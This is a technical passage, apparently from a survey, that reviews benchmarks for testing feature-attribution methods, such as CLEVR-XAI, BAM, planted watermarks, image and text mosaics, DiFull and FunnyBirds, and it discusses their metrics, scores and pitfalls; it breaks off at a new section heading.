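Complex questions involve several objects, so it is less obvious which of them a correct map should highlight. For example, an invented scene has a large red ball in the middle, a small green cylinder and a small blue cube to its left, and a large grey cube and a small yellow ball to its right. The question is "Is there a green object left of the large ball?"

| Step of the program | Objects it returns |
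|---|---|
| Keep the large objects | red ball, grey cube |
| Keep the balls | red ball |
| Check that exactly one is left | red ball |
| Find the objects to its left | green cylinder, blue cube |
| Keep the green ones | green cylinder |
| Check whether any are left | none (the answer is "yes") |

CLEVR-XAI offers four masks for such a question:

- *Unique* contains the objects that pass a uniqueness check, here only the red ball.
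- *Unique First-non-empty* adds the last set of objects before the answer that isn't empty, here the green cylinder.
- *Union* contains the objects returned by any step, here all except the yellow ball.
- *All Objects* contains all five.

Both masks have weaknesses. Unique leaves out the green cylinder, although the answer would be "no" without it. About a tenth of the complex questions have no Unique mask. For example, a question about objects that are either large and purple or green has none because it involves no uniqueness check. Union depends on the order of the program's steps. If the program filtered for balls first and then for large objects, the mask would include the yellow ball and not the grey cube, even though the question means the same.

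A Relation Network doesn't have to follow either order. Some other networks do work in such steps, including the one described in *Transparency by Design* (2018). It is built from modules for operations such as finding metal objects or shifting attention to the right, and each module produces its own attention mask. The researchers tested it on 10,000 CLEVR questions by measuring how often the centre of an attended region fell on the correct objects. The objects from intermediate steps are a more natural ground truth for that kind of network.

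Arras and colleagues left out counting questions, which the network answered less reliably, and existence questions whose answer was "no", since no object matches them. The table gives mass accuracy for seven of the methods and for a uniform map. The uniform map's value is calculated from the average mask sizes.

| Method | Unique | Unique First-non-empty | Union | All Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
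| LRP | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Deconvnet | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Uniform map | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Adding objects to a mask can only raise mass accuracy, and it also raises the score expected by chance. Even after rescaling for chance, LRP's score rises from 0.81 with the Unique mask to 0.95 with the All Objects mask.

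The overall ranking of methods changes little, as Arras and colleagues point out, but some comparisons depend on the mask. Integrated Gradients gains most from the larger masks and, with the Union mask, overtakes Excitation Backprop. Its rank accuracy is 0.01 below that of Guided Backpropagation with the Unique mask and 0.14 above it with Union. Whether it is the better method therefore depends on whether objects from intermediate steps count as relevant, which can't be determined from the masks alone.

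### Checking the masks with colour questions

All of these scores rest on the assumption that the network finds its answer on the target object. For some questions it might use other pixels, such as those of an object's shadow, which can reveal the object's shape but isn't included in the masks. Arras and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions about colour, reasoning that an object's colour can be found only on the object itself. If the network often used pixels outside the target object to answer the remaining questions, colour questions should score clearly higher.

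For the best methods, scores on colour questions were close to the overall scores. LRP scored 0.87 on colour questions and 0.85 overall, Excitation Backprop 0.82 and 0.80, and Integrated Gradients 0.70 and 0.71. Colour questions make up about a quarter of the total, so LRP must average about 0.84 on the others, which is still close to its colour score. The difference was larger for Guided Backpropagation, which scored 0.64 on colour questions and 0.58 overall. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network mainly focuses on the target object whatever the question.

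The result is reassuring, but the check is partly circular because it uses attribution maps to validate the masks that the maps are scored against. A method that tends to highlight objects and miss shadows would give the same scores for both kinds of question, even if the network used the shadows.

The background may also matter for colour questions. Lighting varies between scenes, and the grey surface shows how bright the light is, so a network could use the surface to tell a yellow object in dim light from a brown one in bright light. The background would then be a suppressor variable.

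A more direct test would be to render the scene again without shadows, with a different background or with the other objects removed, and see whether the answers change. Shah and colleagues did something similar when they blanked out the null block in BlockMNIST.

Clark and colleagues object more broadly that CLEVR-XAI and some other earlier benchmarks test too narrow a range of methods on problems that are too easy.

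### Tuning on the benchmark

Arras and colleagues tried several versions of most methods on the simple questions and reported the one that best matched the target object. The settings they varied included the LRP rules, the amount of SmoothGrad noise, the Integrated Gradients baseline, the Grad-CAM layer and the way of pooling the three colour channels.

The choice of pooling can change a score more than the choice of method does. In the first version of the study, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.56 when pooling took the largest absolute value of the three channels and 0.80 when it summed their squares. Integrated Gradients rose from 0.39 to 0.68, and Gradient × Input from 0.15 to 0.29. LRP came first and Gradient × Input last under all six kinds of pooling tested, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

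Tuning every method is fairer than comparing one that has good default settings with another that doesn't. But like the tuning of PatternLocal, it measures what a method can achieve when someone already knows the answer. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this for SmoothGrad and VarGrad, attributing their advantage over the plain gradient to tuning. Because tuning rewards agreement with the mask, it also favours settings that leave out shadows, even if the network uses them.

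LRP beats Excitation Backprop, 0.85 to 0.80, because of the rule it uses in the first layer, which is designed for pixel values. In every other layer, this version of LRP uses the same rule as Excitation Backprop. In the first version of the study, LRP used that shared rule throughout and scored 0.80. Samek, one of LRP's developers, welcomes its strong showing in *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute. People who develop a method usually know which of its many variants are worth trying, though this doesn't make the comparison wrong.

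Arras and colleagues reused the settings from the simple questions for the complex ones, and LRP stayed ahead with the most selective masks. This partly checks the settings, but the network and the type of scene were the same, so it doesn't show that the settings would suit another network.

Later work with the dataset found that LRP's score can change even when the network's function does not. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, studied batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale features by fixed amounts once training is over. Anyone can merge such a layer into the next one without affecting the output. Suppose one layer subtracts 3 from $x_1$ and the next adds $x_2$:

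$$y=(x_1-3)+x_2$$

For $x_1=4$ and $x_2=1$, the output is 2. This LRP rule divides relevance in proportion to positive contributions. With separate layers, the addition receives 1 and 1, so each feature gets half the relevance. Merging the layers gives the formula $x_1+x_2-3$, where the positive contributions are 4 and 1, so $x_1$ gets 80%.

On complex questions with the Union mask, merging layers raised LRP's rank accuracy from 0.54 to 0.63 and lowered Excitation Backprop's from 0.66 to 0.62, which reversed their order. So LRP's position relative to other methods depends on how the network's layers are written, as well as on what the network computes. Arras and colleagues had measured a rank accuracy of 0.70 for both methods on questions without counting. Pahde and colleagues found the same sensitivity to pooling. With merged layers, LRP's mass accuracy on simple questions was 0.83 with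 squaring and 0.46 without.

### Newer networks

The results date from 2020 and 2021 and describe one small convolutional network. Most current systems that answer questions about images are much larger and use transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) notes that CLEVR-XAI provides ground truth mainly for convolutional models. It compares 14 attribution methods on 10 newer architectures and finds that no earlier method was reliable on all the transformer families. Grad-CAM produced sensible maps for several of them, but on EfficientViT it did worse in the pointing game than a randomly placed point. Classic LRP could not run on several architectures because it had no rules for some of their layers. The paper's own method, also called HiLRP, adds the missing rules. The CLEVR-XAI ranking therefore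 can't be assumed to hold for these networks.

Vision-language models take images and text as input and reply in text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) points out that the evidence for their answers is spread over both kinds of input, so an attribution method has to treat both fairly. The Relation Network also reads a question, but Arras and colleagues scored only the attribution to the image. This is reasonable when the question specifies what to look for and the answer is in the picture, but in a conversation the answer may already be in the text.

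*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses CLEVR-like scenes to separate these cases. The model first identifies which quarter of the image contains a certain object, then counts the objects of a given colour in that quarter. The researchers control the first reply: in one condition it names only the quarter, in another it also lists the objects there by colour and shape, and in a third it lists only their shapes. After the list with colours and shapes, the model could count the objects without using the image again, in which case a mask over them would no longer mark what it used.

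Many commercial models also have private internals, so gradients and LRP can't be used. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) introduces a method that needs only inputs and outputs. It hides whole objects in different combinations and estimates each object's Shapley value from the changes in the model's reply. This can help identify which object mattered, but not which part of it.

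Xiong and Jin (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested eleven attribution methods on six open models. They used regions marked by experts, keeping only cases where editing the region showed that it had caused the model's answer. The colour questions in CLEVR-XAI can't replace this check. The methods often failed to find the region, whether the models answered directly or reasoned step by step.

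## Photographs with pasted objects, planted marks and mosaics

CLEVR images show simple solids on a grey surface, so a network has little to use except the objects. A photograph also contains textures, lighting and a background that may predict the label, so a designer who adds an object or mark can't assume that the network will use it. The designs in this section address this problem by comparing two networks on the same pixels, making the original photograph useless for predicting the label, or tiling whole photographs of different classes.

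### One picture, two networks

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a dataset made by pasting objects into scenes at random positions. Ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, appear in ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each combination has 1,000 images, so neither the object nor the scene helps predict the other. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both on images missing either the object or the scene.

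| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the pasted dog clearly matters more to the object network than to the scene network. But this result doesn't establish how much attribution the dog should get in either case. The scene network does slightly better without the object, and its confidence in most of its correct answers rises, so the object probably has some influence on it, mostly harmful. The object network may rely only on the dog's head. A mask would require a definite answer for each network, whereas BAM's ground truth specifies only which of two attributions should be larger.

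Yang and Kim scale each map to run from 0 to 1 and average it over the object's pixels. The difference between the two networks is the model contrast score:

$$\mathrm{MCS}=G_{\text{object}}(f_{\text{object}})-G_{\text{object}}(f_{\text{scene}})$$

If the averages are 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 0.3. A method that outlines the dog equally brightly for both networks scores 0, however convincing its maps look. A method that always produces a blank map also scores 0, although it would pass a test that only checked for low attribution in the scene network. Nobody knows how large the difference should be, so a higher score doesn't always mean more accurate attributions. Of the methods that produce attribution maps, Grad-CAM scored highest. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed between the two networks.

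In a finer version of the test, Yang and Kim trained ten scene networks. For the first, dogs appeared only in bamboo forests and were a useful clue. Each further network had dogs in one more type of scene, until they appeared in all ten and were useless as a clue. Removing the dog from bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to six types of scene, and by at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more. This looks more like a step than the general decline in the dog's importance that Yang and Kim describe. A method whose attribution to the dog fell smoothly would therefore match the test's design better than the networks' behavior. Grad-CAM followed the actual drop in accuracy more closely than the other map-producing methods.

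Yang and Kim also compared the same scene network's maps for images with and without the pasted object. The object is less useful to this network than the scenery it covers, so its pixels should receive less attribution than the scenery did. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this condition most often. In another test, they computed a dog-like patch that left the network's outputs almost unchanged. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the patch much more attribution than the original pixels in over 80% of images. Integrated Gradients multiplies by pixel values, so a conspicuous patch can show up in its maps even if it doesn't affect the output. But an unchanged output doesn't prove that the patch's pixels have no effect, because some may raise the score and others lower it by the same amount, and a faithful map could show both.

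The plain gradient did well in these two tests but had a low contrast score, so the choice of test affects which method looks best even within BAM.

### Marks that the network has to use

BAM's evidence about what each network uses comes partly from objects on grey backgrounds, which neither network saw in training. Zhou and colleagues point out that accuracy on such images may be low because the images are unfamiliar. They also found a more serious problem in a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds by Adebayo and others, in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on the dataset was highly accurate with either the animal or the background alone, although the designers expected attribution only on the background.

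Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoid this by weakening the link between the photograph and its label before they add a mark. Suppose a dataset contains photographs of two similar seabirds, the common tern and Forster's tern. For each photograph, the designer keeps the correct label with probability 0.7 and switches it with probability 0.3. Even a network that recognises the species perfectly can't tell which labels the designer switched. If it answers with the true species, it is right 70% of the time, and if it answers with the other species, 30%. No strategy based on the original photograph can do better than 70%. For two classes and a probability $r$ of keeping the label, the limit is

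$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

The designer then adds a watermark to every photograph whose new label is "common tern". A network that checks for the watermark can be right every time, so a network with an expected accuracy of 95% must be using it.

A network could also beat the limit by luck on a small test set. If it ignores the watermark, the probability of at least $k$ correct answers out of $N$ is at most

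$$\sum_{n=k}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

If accuracy is limited to 70%, the probability of at least 19 correct answers out of 20 is 0.8%. The probability of at least 190 out of 200, which is also 95%, is below $10^{-18}$.

This proves that the network uses the mark, but not that it uses nothing else. For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues therefore set $r$ to 0.5, which removes any relation between the original photograph and the label. They trained 100 networks, each on a pair of easily confused bird species and one of five marks:

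- blur around the edge of the picture
- a darkened centre
- a vertical stripe with shifted colours
- a vertical stripe of random pixels
- a watermark with "IMG" and four digits, placed at random within a rectangle

Only one class received the mark. As in the linear task of XAI-TRIS, the mask covers every place where the mark could appear, even for images without it.

Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues expected almost all of the attribution in these networks to fall inside the mask, but none of the five methods they tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, or a score of 0.48 after rescaling for chance.

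The expected score of 1 may be too strict for some of the marks. Nothing outside the region predicts the label, but the rest of the photograph could act as a suppressor variable. For example, a network may need the surroundings to tell whether someone has darkened the centre. It should need much less context to detect a watermark.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect the watermark and default to the other class when it is missing. LIME can test the effect of a watermark by covering it up, but it can't easily add one to a photograph that has none. A developer who looked only at maps for unmarked images might therefore never learn that the network relied on the watermark.

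Attribution to the mark should also rise during training, as accuracy increases and the network learns to rely on the mark. Only SHAP on watermarks showed this clearly. It also gave larger watermarks more attribution than smaller ones, although developers most need help finding marks they would overlook. For the other combinations of method and mark, attribution showed no consistent trend with visibility.

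For another 120 networks, Zhou and colleagues varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so that the bird species became an increasingly useful clue. There is no single right way to divide the credit in this case, but Shapley values set a range. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the mark alone gives 1, and the original photograph alone gives at most $r$. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be added, the mark's share of the total gain is at least

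$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\big]}{1-0.5}=1.5-r$$

At $r=0.8$, the mark should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, and the gradient followed the expected range only for images that had the watermark. For the other marks, neither method showed this trend. These results are weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the formula divides accuracy over the whole dataset, while an attribution map usually divides or describes the output for one image.

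The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues took beer reviews, assigned random labels, and changed every article to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. A network with over 97% accuracy gave only 8.6% of its attention to the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Attention weights set how much each word's representation contributes to the prediction, and people often read them as explanations. In this network, the representations already contained information from neighbouring words, so attention to "beer" may have carried information about the "the" before it. The network could therefore work without highlighting the articles, and a reader can't treat its attention weights as measures of word importance.

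In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted predictive words in text for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network. Some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simple worked very well for BERT. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method this way before any real use, by training a network that has to rely on a known mark and checking that the method finds it.

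### Mosaics of whole photographs

Planting marks requires training a new network. Mosaics can test a network that already exists, and they need only the class labels of ordinary photographs. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, put four photographs in a two-by-two grid. Two belong to a target class, such as cats, and two to other classes. The attribution method then explains the network's score for "cat", and the Focus score is the share of positive attribution on the two cat photographs:

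$$\text{Focus}=\frac{R(\text{tile}_1)+R(\text{tile}_2)}{R(\text{whole mosaic})}$$

This score is mass accuracy with a mask covering half the image, so chance level is 0.5. It does not penalize attribution anywhere within a cat photograph, even on a sofa, because the network may have learned to associate sofas with cats. Fresz and colleagues built their signed scores on the same kind of mosaic.

Each photograph keeps its original size and pixels. Arias-Duart and colleagues say that only the borders between tiles are unlike the training images, but the network has also never had to classify four photographs at once. As a check, they compared a network trained on cats and dogs with one that had random weights. Grad-CAM's average Focus was 0.94 for the trained network and 0.49 for the random one. Scores were higher when the two target photographs were side by side or one above the other, so they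 placed the tiles at random.

They then tested six methods on three networks and four datasets. The table gives each method's lowest and highest average score over the twelve combinations, or over six for LIME, which was too slow to run on all of them.

| Method | Lowest Focus | Highest Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.60 | 0.76 |
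| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Scores were generally higher for more accurate networks, which suggests that some of the misplaced attribution came from the networks rather than the methods. Arias-Duart and colleagues found examples of this. In one mosaic, Grad-CAM's map for "peacock" highlighted the round scale on an iguana's jaw, which resembles the eye-like spots on a peacock's feathers. The Focus was 0.49, compared with 0.82 for a mosaic of the same two classes in which the scale was hardly visible. The network also seemed to recognise classrooms by their tables, and the score fell from 0.85 to 0.60 when a classroom photograph showed no tables. Such maps can lower the score and still be faithful to the network. Arias-Duart and colleagues use low scores to search for these confusions, but this works only if the attribution method is already reliable.

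The grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, is similar, except that each class appears in at most one tile. The score is the share of positive attribution in that tile, so chance is 0.25 for a two-by-two grid and 0.11 for a three-by-three grid. Despite its name, the game measures mass accuracy, not the position of the highest pixel. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) includes it in tests of explanations for very large images, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adapts it by counting only pixels certified to be among the highest-ranked in the grid.

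Evaluators usually build the grid from photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. This makes it less likely that a tile contains evidence for another tile's class, but doesn't rule it out. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two breeds of dog, each of which the network classifies correctly on its own. In the grid, the features of one dog affect the score for the other breed. If the correct tile contributes 8 units to that score and the other tile contributes 4, a map that matches these contributions exactly gets 8/12, or 0.67, while a map that assigns nothing to the other tile gets 1.

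### Cutting the connections between tiles

Rao and colleagues solve this by changing the network. In their test, called DiFull, each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the final classifier. The score for the top-left tile's class is then

$$s=h(\phi(x_1))$$

where $x_1$ is the top-left tile, $\phi$ stands for the convolutional layers and $h$ for the classifier. The other tiles $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ don't appear in the formula, so no change to them can affect the score. Covering them with grey would not give the same guarantee, since a network can respond to a grey square. Any attribution outside the top-left tile is now certainly wrong, even if another tile shows the same kind of animal. Rao and colleagues exploit this by putting a photograph of the same class in the opposite corner.

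Grad-CAM highlights both photographs, because of the averaging step that Arras and colleagues blamed for its low scores on CLEVR-XAI. Suppose the top-left and bottom-right tiles each contain a butterfly, and one feature map has the value 1 on both butterfly tiles and 0 on the others. The gradient of the top-left score is 1 on the top-left tile and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid, which gives a weight of 1/4, and multiplies the whole feature map by it:

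| Tile | Feature map | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Gradient multiplied tile by tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (butterfly, connected) | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right (butterfly, disconnected) | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Half of Grad-CAM's attribution falls on a butterfly that has no influence on the score. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradient, avoids the error.

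This fault is real but doesn't affect all networks. Many, including the ResNet family, end by averaging each feature map over all positions, so the gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same at every position and averaging the gradient loses nothing. The error arises when a network treats positions differently, for example if it has learned to check one fixed corner of the image.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input necessarily scored almost perfectly on DiFull, since the gradient is exactly zero for any pixel without influence. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected tile doesn't change the model's score. RISE did poorly. It covers random parts of the image and credits the pixels that stayed visible when the model's score was high. With a limited number of random masks, an irrelevant pixel can get credit because it happened to be visible together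 with relevant ones.

LRP also scored almost perfectly, but it lacks the same guarantee. An extended version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), shows that rewriting the network without changing the function it computes can make LRP give high attribution to pixels with no influence.

Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse check that every faithful method should pass but unfaithful methods can also pass. A map that is equally bright over the whole correct tile scores 1, regardless of which parts of the tile the network uses. Scoring attribution inside the tile would require knowing how the network processes it, which is possible with networks built by hand.

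DiFull also turns the network into one that nobody would normally use. A milder version, DiPart, gives each tile its own classifier but lets the convolutional layers process the grid as a single image, so some information can pass between tiles. The methods scored about the same on both.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer and explains only the classifier above it, while Integrated Gradients normally explains the entire network, from the pixels up. Rao and colleagues argue that this makes Grad-CAM's task much easier, so comparisons such as the Focus table reflect the choice of layer as well as the quality of the method.

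To separate the two, they split the network into a lower part, treated as fixed preprocessing, and an upper part, which every method has to explain. They place the split at the input, in the middle or at the last convolutional layer, and enlarge the resulting maps to image size. The 2023 version covers seven convolutional networks, with 2,000 attributions per method in each test.

In the grid pointing game, most gradient-based methods scored near chance at the input. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did about as well as Grad-CAM. At the input, Grad-CAM highlighted edges in all four tiles and scored below a uniform map. Its usual advantage over these two methods therefore comes largely from being applied at the last layer. However, maps that explain only the last layer are coarse and leave out most of the network's computation.

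The scores at the input were low partly because the game ignores negative attribution. Suppose the correct tile contains +6 and −4, and each of the other three contains +5 and −5. The correct tile has 6 of the 21 units of positive attribution, for a score of 0.29, barely above chance. But the values in each of the other tiles sum to zero, so all the net attribution is in the correct tile. Rao and colleagues found that blurring the maps, which averages neighbouring positive and negative values, raised the scores considerably. On one network, VGG19, blurred Integrated Gradients at the input beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. The blur window was 257 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel tiles, so the map could show which tile mattered but little about where in the tile.

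Blurring helped Gradient × Input on VGG19, but not on the same network with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to batch normalisation layers scrambling the signs of individual contributions, so that averaging no longer brings out the correct tile.

LRP was the only gradient-based method with high scores at every layer, including the input, but this depended on how much extra weight it gave positive contributions as it worked back through the network. It localised well at the input when the extra weight was large or negative contributions were left out altogether, and poorly when there was little or no extra weight. Rao and colleagues think the successful settings preserve the signs from the last layer, so the map at the input largely repeats which tile was positive in that layer. LRP then scores well even though it leaves out part of what the network computes,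 the negative contributions in the layers between.

### Mosaics of sentences

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, apply the mosaic idea to text classifiers. For a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, they join two positive and two negative sentences in random order, with a separator between them, and use an attribution method to explain one of the classes. Positive attribution should fall on sentences of that class and negative attribution on the others. They divide each sentence's attribution by the sentence's length so that long sentences don't dominate. The TextFocus score is the share of attribution with the correct sign, and chance is again 0.5.

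They tested six methods on versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained for three tasks. For the longer IMDB reviews, they used two texts per mosaic instead of four.

| Method | Short film reviews (SST-2) | IMDB reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gradient, Gradient × Activation, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

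When the model's weights were random, the score of Integrated Gradients on SST-2 fell to 0.51, so the method's success depends on what the model has learned. The score also depends slightly on the baseline. Mariotti and colleagues tried five special tokens as baselines, in place of the black image used for photographs, and the token for unknown words worked best.

The chance-level result for the plain gradient may be due more to the scoring than to the gradient. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and Mariotti and colleagues averaged the gradient over that list to get one signed value per word. This average describes how the output would change if all the numbers rose slightly, which doesn't show whether the word supports the class. Other researchers often use the gradient's overall size instead, but that is never negative, so it would receive no credit for negative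 attribution.

As with the image mosaics before DiFull, attribution to the wrong part of a TextFocus mosaic isn't certain to be an error. A review labelled positive may criticise the acting, and attributing part of the "negative" score to that criticism would be correct. DistilBERT also combines information from all the sentences in the mosaic, so the words in one can change how the model interprets another. Mariotti and colleagues looked for such effects by changing the order of the sentences and found no significant difference. They also repeated the same sentence within a mosaic, and its words kept much the same order of importance in each position. But neither check cuts the connections between sentences, so such effects can't be ruled out.

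## Ground truth taken from the model: removing parts and building networks by hand

When a TextFocus map highlights the wrong sentence, the method may have made a mistake, or the language model may have used that sentence. Similarly, when a map misses a planted region, the map may be wrong, or the network may never have learned to use the region. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*.

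In one of the paper's examples, a designer generates clusters of points in a plane and decides in advance which coordinates matter for each cluster. The horizontal coordinate isn't supposed to matter for one cluster, but a small network trained on the data uses it to separate that cluster from its neighbour, so a faithful attribution would score badly. Akhavan Rahnama finds the same problem in deletion tests, retraining and weight randomisation, and exempts only tests that derive the correct answer from the model being explained.

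Deriving the answer is easy for a logistic regression, whose log odds are a sum with one term per feature:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots$$

Even here, the ground truth could be either the weights or the terms of the weighted sum. With weights of 2 and −1 and the input (1, 3), the first feature has the larger weight, but the second has the term that is larger in magnitude (−3, compared with 2). Some benchmarks use the weights, so every input has the same correct answer. Akhavan Rahnama argues for the terms, which vary with the input, but concedes that a method may explain a logistic regression correctly and still fail on a deep network.

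Researchers have removed parts of a deep network's input and measured its response, set a network's weights by hand, or trained a network to follow a chosen rule and checked that it did.

### Birds with missing parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) remove parts from computer-drawn birds. Every bird has a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail attached to the same neutral body. These parts can be combined in 2,592 ways, and the researchers chose 50 combinations at random to serve as species. The 50,000 training images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

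Hesse and colleagues include incomplete birds in the training data because even a bird redrawn without its beak would be out of distribution for a network trained only on complete birds. If several species fit the remaining parts, the training label divides the probability equally among them.

They compare each part's importance, the drop in the network's score for the species without it, with the total attribution within the part. A part counts as marked if it holds more than a certain share of the map's attribution. Hesse and colleagues run six tests:

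| Property | Test | Result for a good map |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Remove each part in turn | The map ranks the parts by the drop in the score |
| Completeness | Keep only the marked parts | The network predicts the same species |
| Completeness | Remove the marked parts | The network predicts a different species |
| Completeness | Compare the marked parts with the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species | The map covers one of these sets |
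| Completeness | Remove each part and background object in turn | The map leaves out those that lower the score by less than 5% |
| Contrastivity | Explain two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird | Each pair gets more attribution in the explanation of its own species |

The scores run from 0 to 1, but the chance level isn't always 0. The correctness score is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\rho$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two sets of importances, so random attribution gets 0.5 on average. Random attribution also gets 0.5 for contrastivity, while a map that is the same for every species gets 0 because the test requires the two explanations to differ.

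Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. BagNet, a network that scores small image patches separately and adds up the results, did best overall, followed by a version of LRP for vision transformers. Among the methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients had the best average. LIME's explanations were about as complete but showed little about how much each part mattered. Taking absolute values of Integrated Gradients slightly lowered its overall score, apparently because negative values help show which parts don't belong to a species.

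These methods all scored higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, and their ranking changed from one network to another. Correctness was consistently their weak point. The maps tended to find the important areas but didn't reliably order them by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either the methods are at fault or an attribution map is too simple a description of the network.

Researchers can also use the birds to test explanations that aren't attribution maps. ProtoPNet explains a prediction by pairing a patch of the test image with a similar patch from the training data. Of 1,000 such patches, only 510 touched the same part of the bird as their partner, and 26.3% of the patches touched no part.

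*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) applies the idea to ImageNet photographs, which can't be rendered again with a part missing. Hesse and colleagues instead train the network on photographs with one patch deleted, so that such images fall within its training distribution. They choose the patch without regard to the image, so its position carries no information about the class. They then correlate the attribution of each patch with the drop in the network's output when they delete that patch. Unlike ROAR, this method computes the attributions and tests the deletions on the same network, although that network is still not the one a user would otherwise have trained.

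In this ranking of 23 methods, networks designed to be explainable scored far higher than standard ones, and Integrated Gradients could beat both Grad-CAM-like methods and methods that alter the input. Using SmoothGrad or taking absolute values lowered the scores. Deeper and wider networks had worse attributions, and accuracy traded off against attribution quality.

### When one of two parts is enough

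The drop in output is a fact about the network, but it can be a poor measure of importance. Suppose a network's score is $f=\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is 1 if the bird has its beak and 0 if not, and $b$ is the same for the wings. With both parts present, removing either one leaves the score at 1, so this measure gives both an importance of zero, even though removing both lowers the score to 0. Shapley values handle this better because they average each part's contribution over the two orders in which the parts can be added. The first part added raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each part gets ½.

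If the network needs both parts, so that $f=\min(a,b)$, the error is in the opposite direction. Removing either part lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each gets an importance of 1, and the two importances add up to twice the output. The Shapley values are again ½ each.

The FunnyBirds' parts must often be redundant, because the 50 species use so few of the 2,592 possible combinations that four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. By a rough calculation, a bird without its tail still fits only one species about 86% of the time, and a bird without its eyes about 96%. When only one species fits, the training label still assigns it full probability, so an ideal network's prediction wouldn't change. Hesse and colleagues use the score before the network converts it into a probability, and this score can fall even if the prediction stays the same. But the ranking of the parts may then depend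 on small differences that hardly affect the decision, which could be one reason every method did badly on correctness.

The completeness tests also conflict in such cases. For the network that computes $\max(a,b)$, a map that marks only the beak passes when the evaluator keeps only the marked part, because the beak alone is enough, but fails when the evaluator removes it, because the wings alone are also enough.

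Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the network as if it processed each part separately, though real networks need not. They argue that because most explanations give one number per feature, it makes little sense yet to test for more. However, Shapley values also give one number per feature, and they reflect redundancy between parts. A bird with five removable parts has only 32 versions, so one could draw them all and compute the exact Shapley values.

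### Silhouettes, time series and tables

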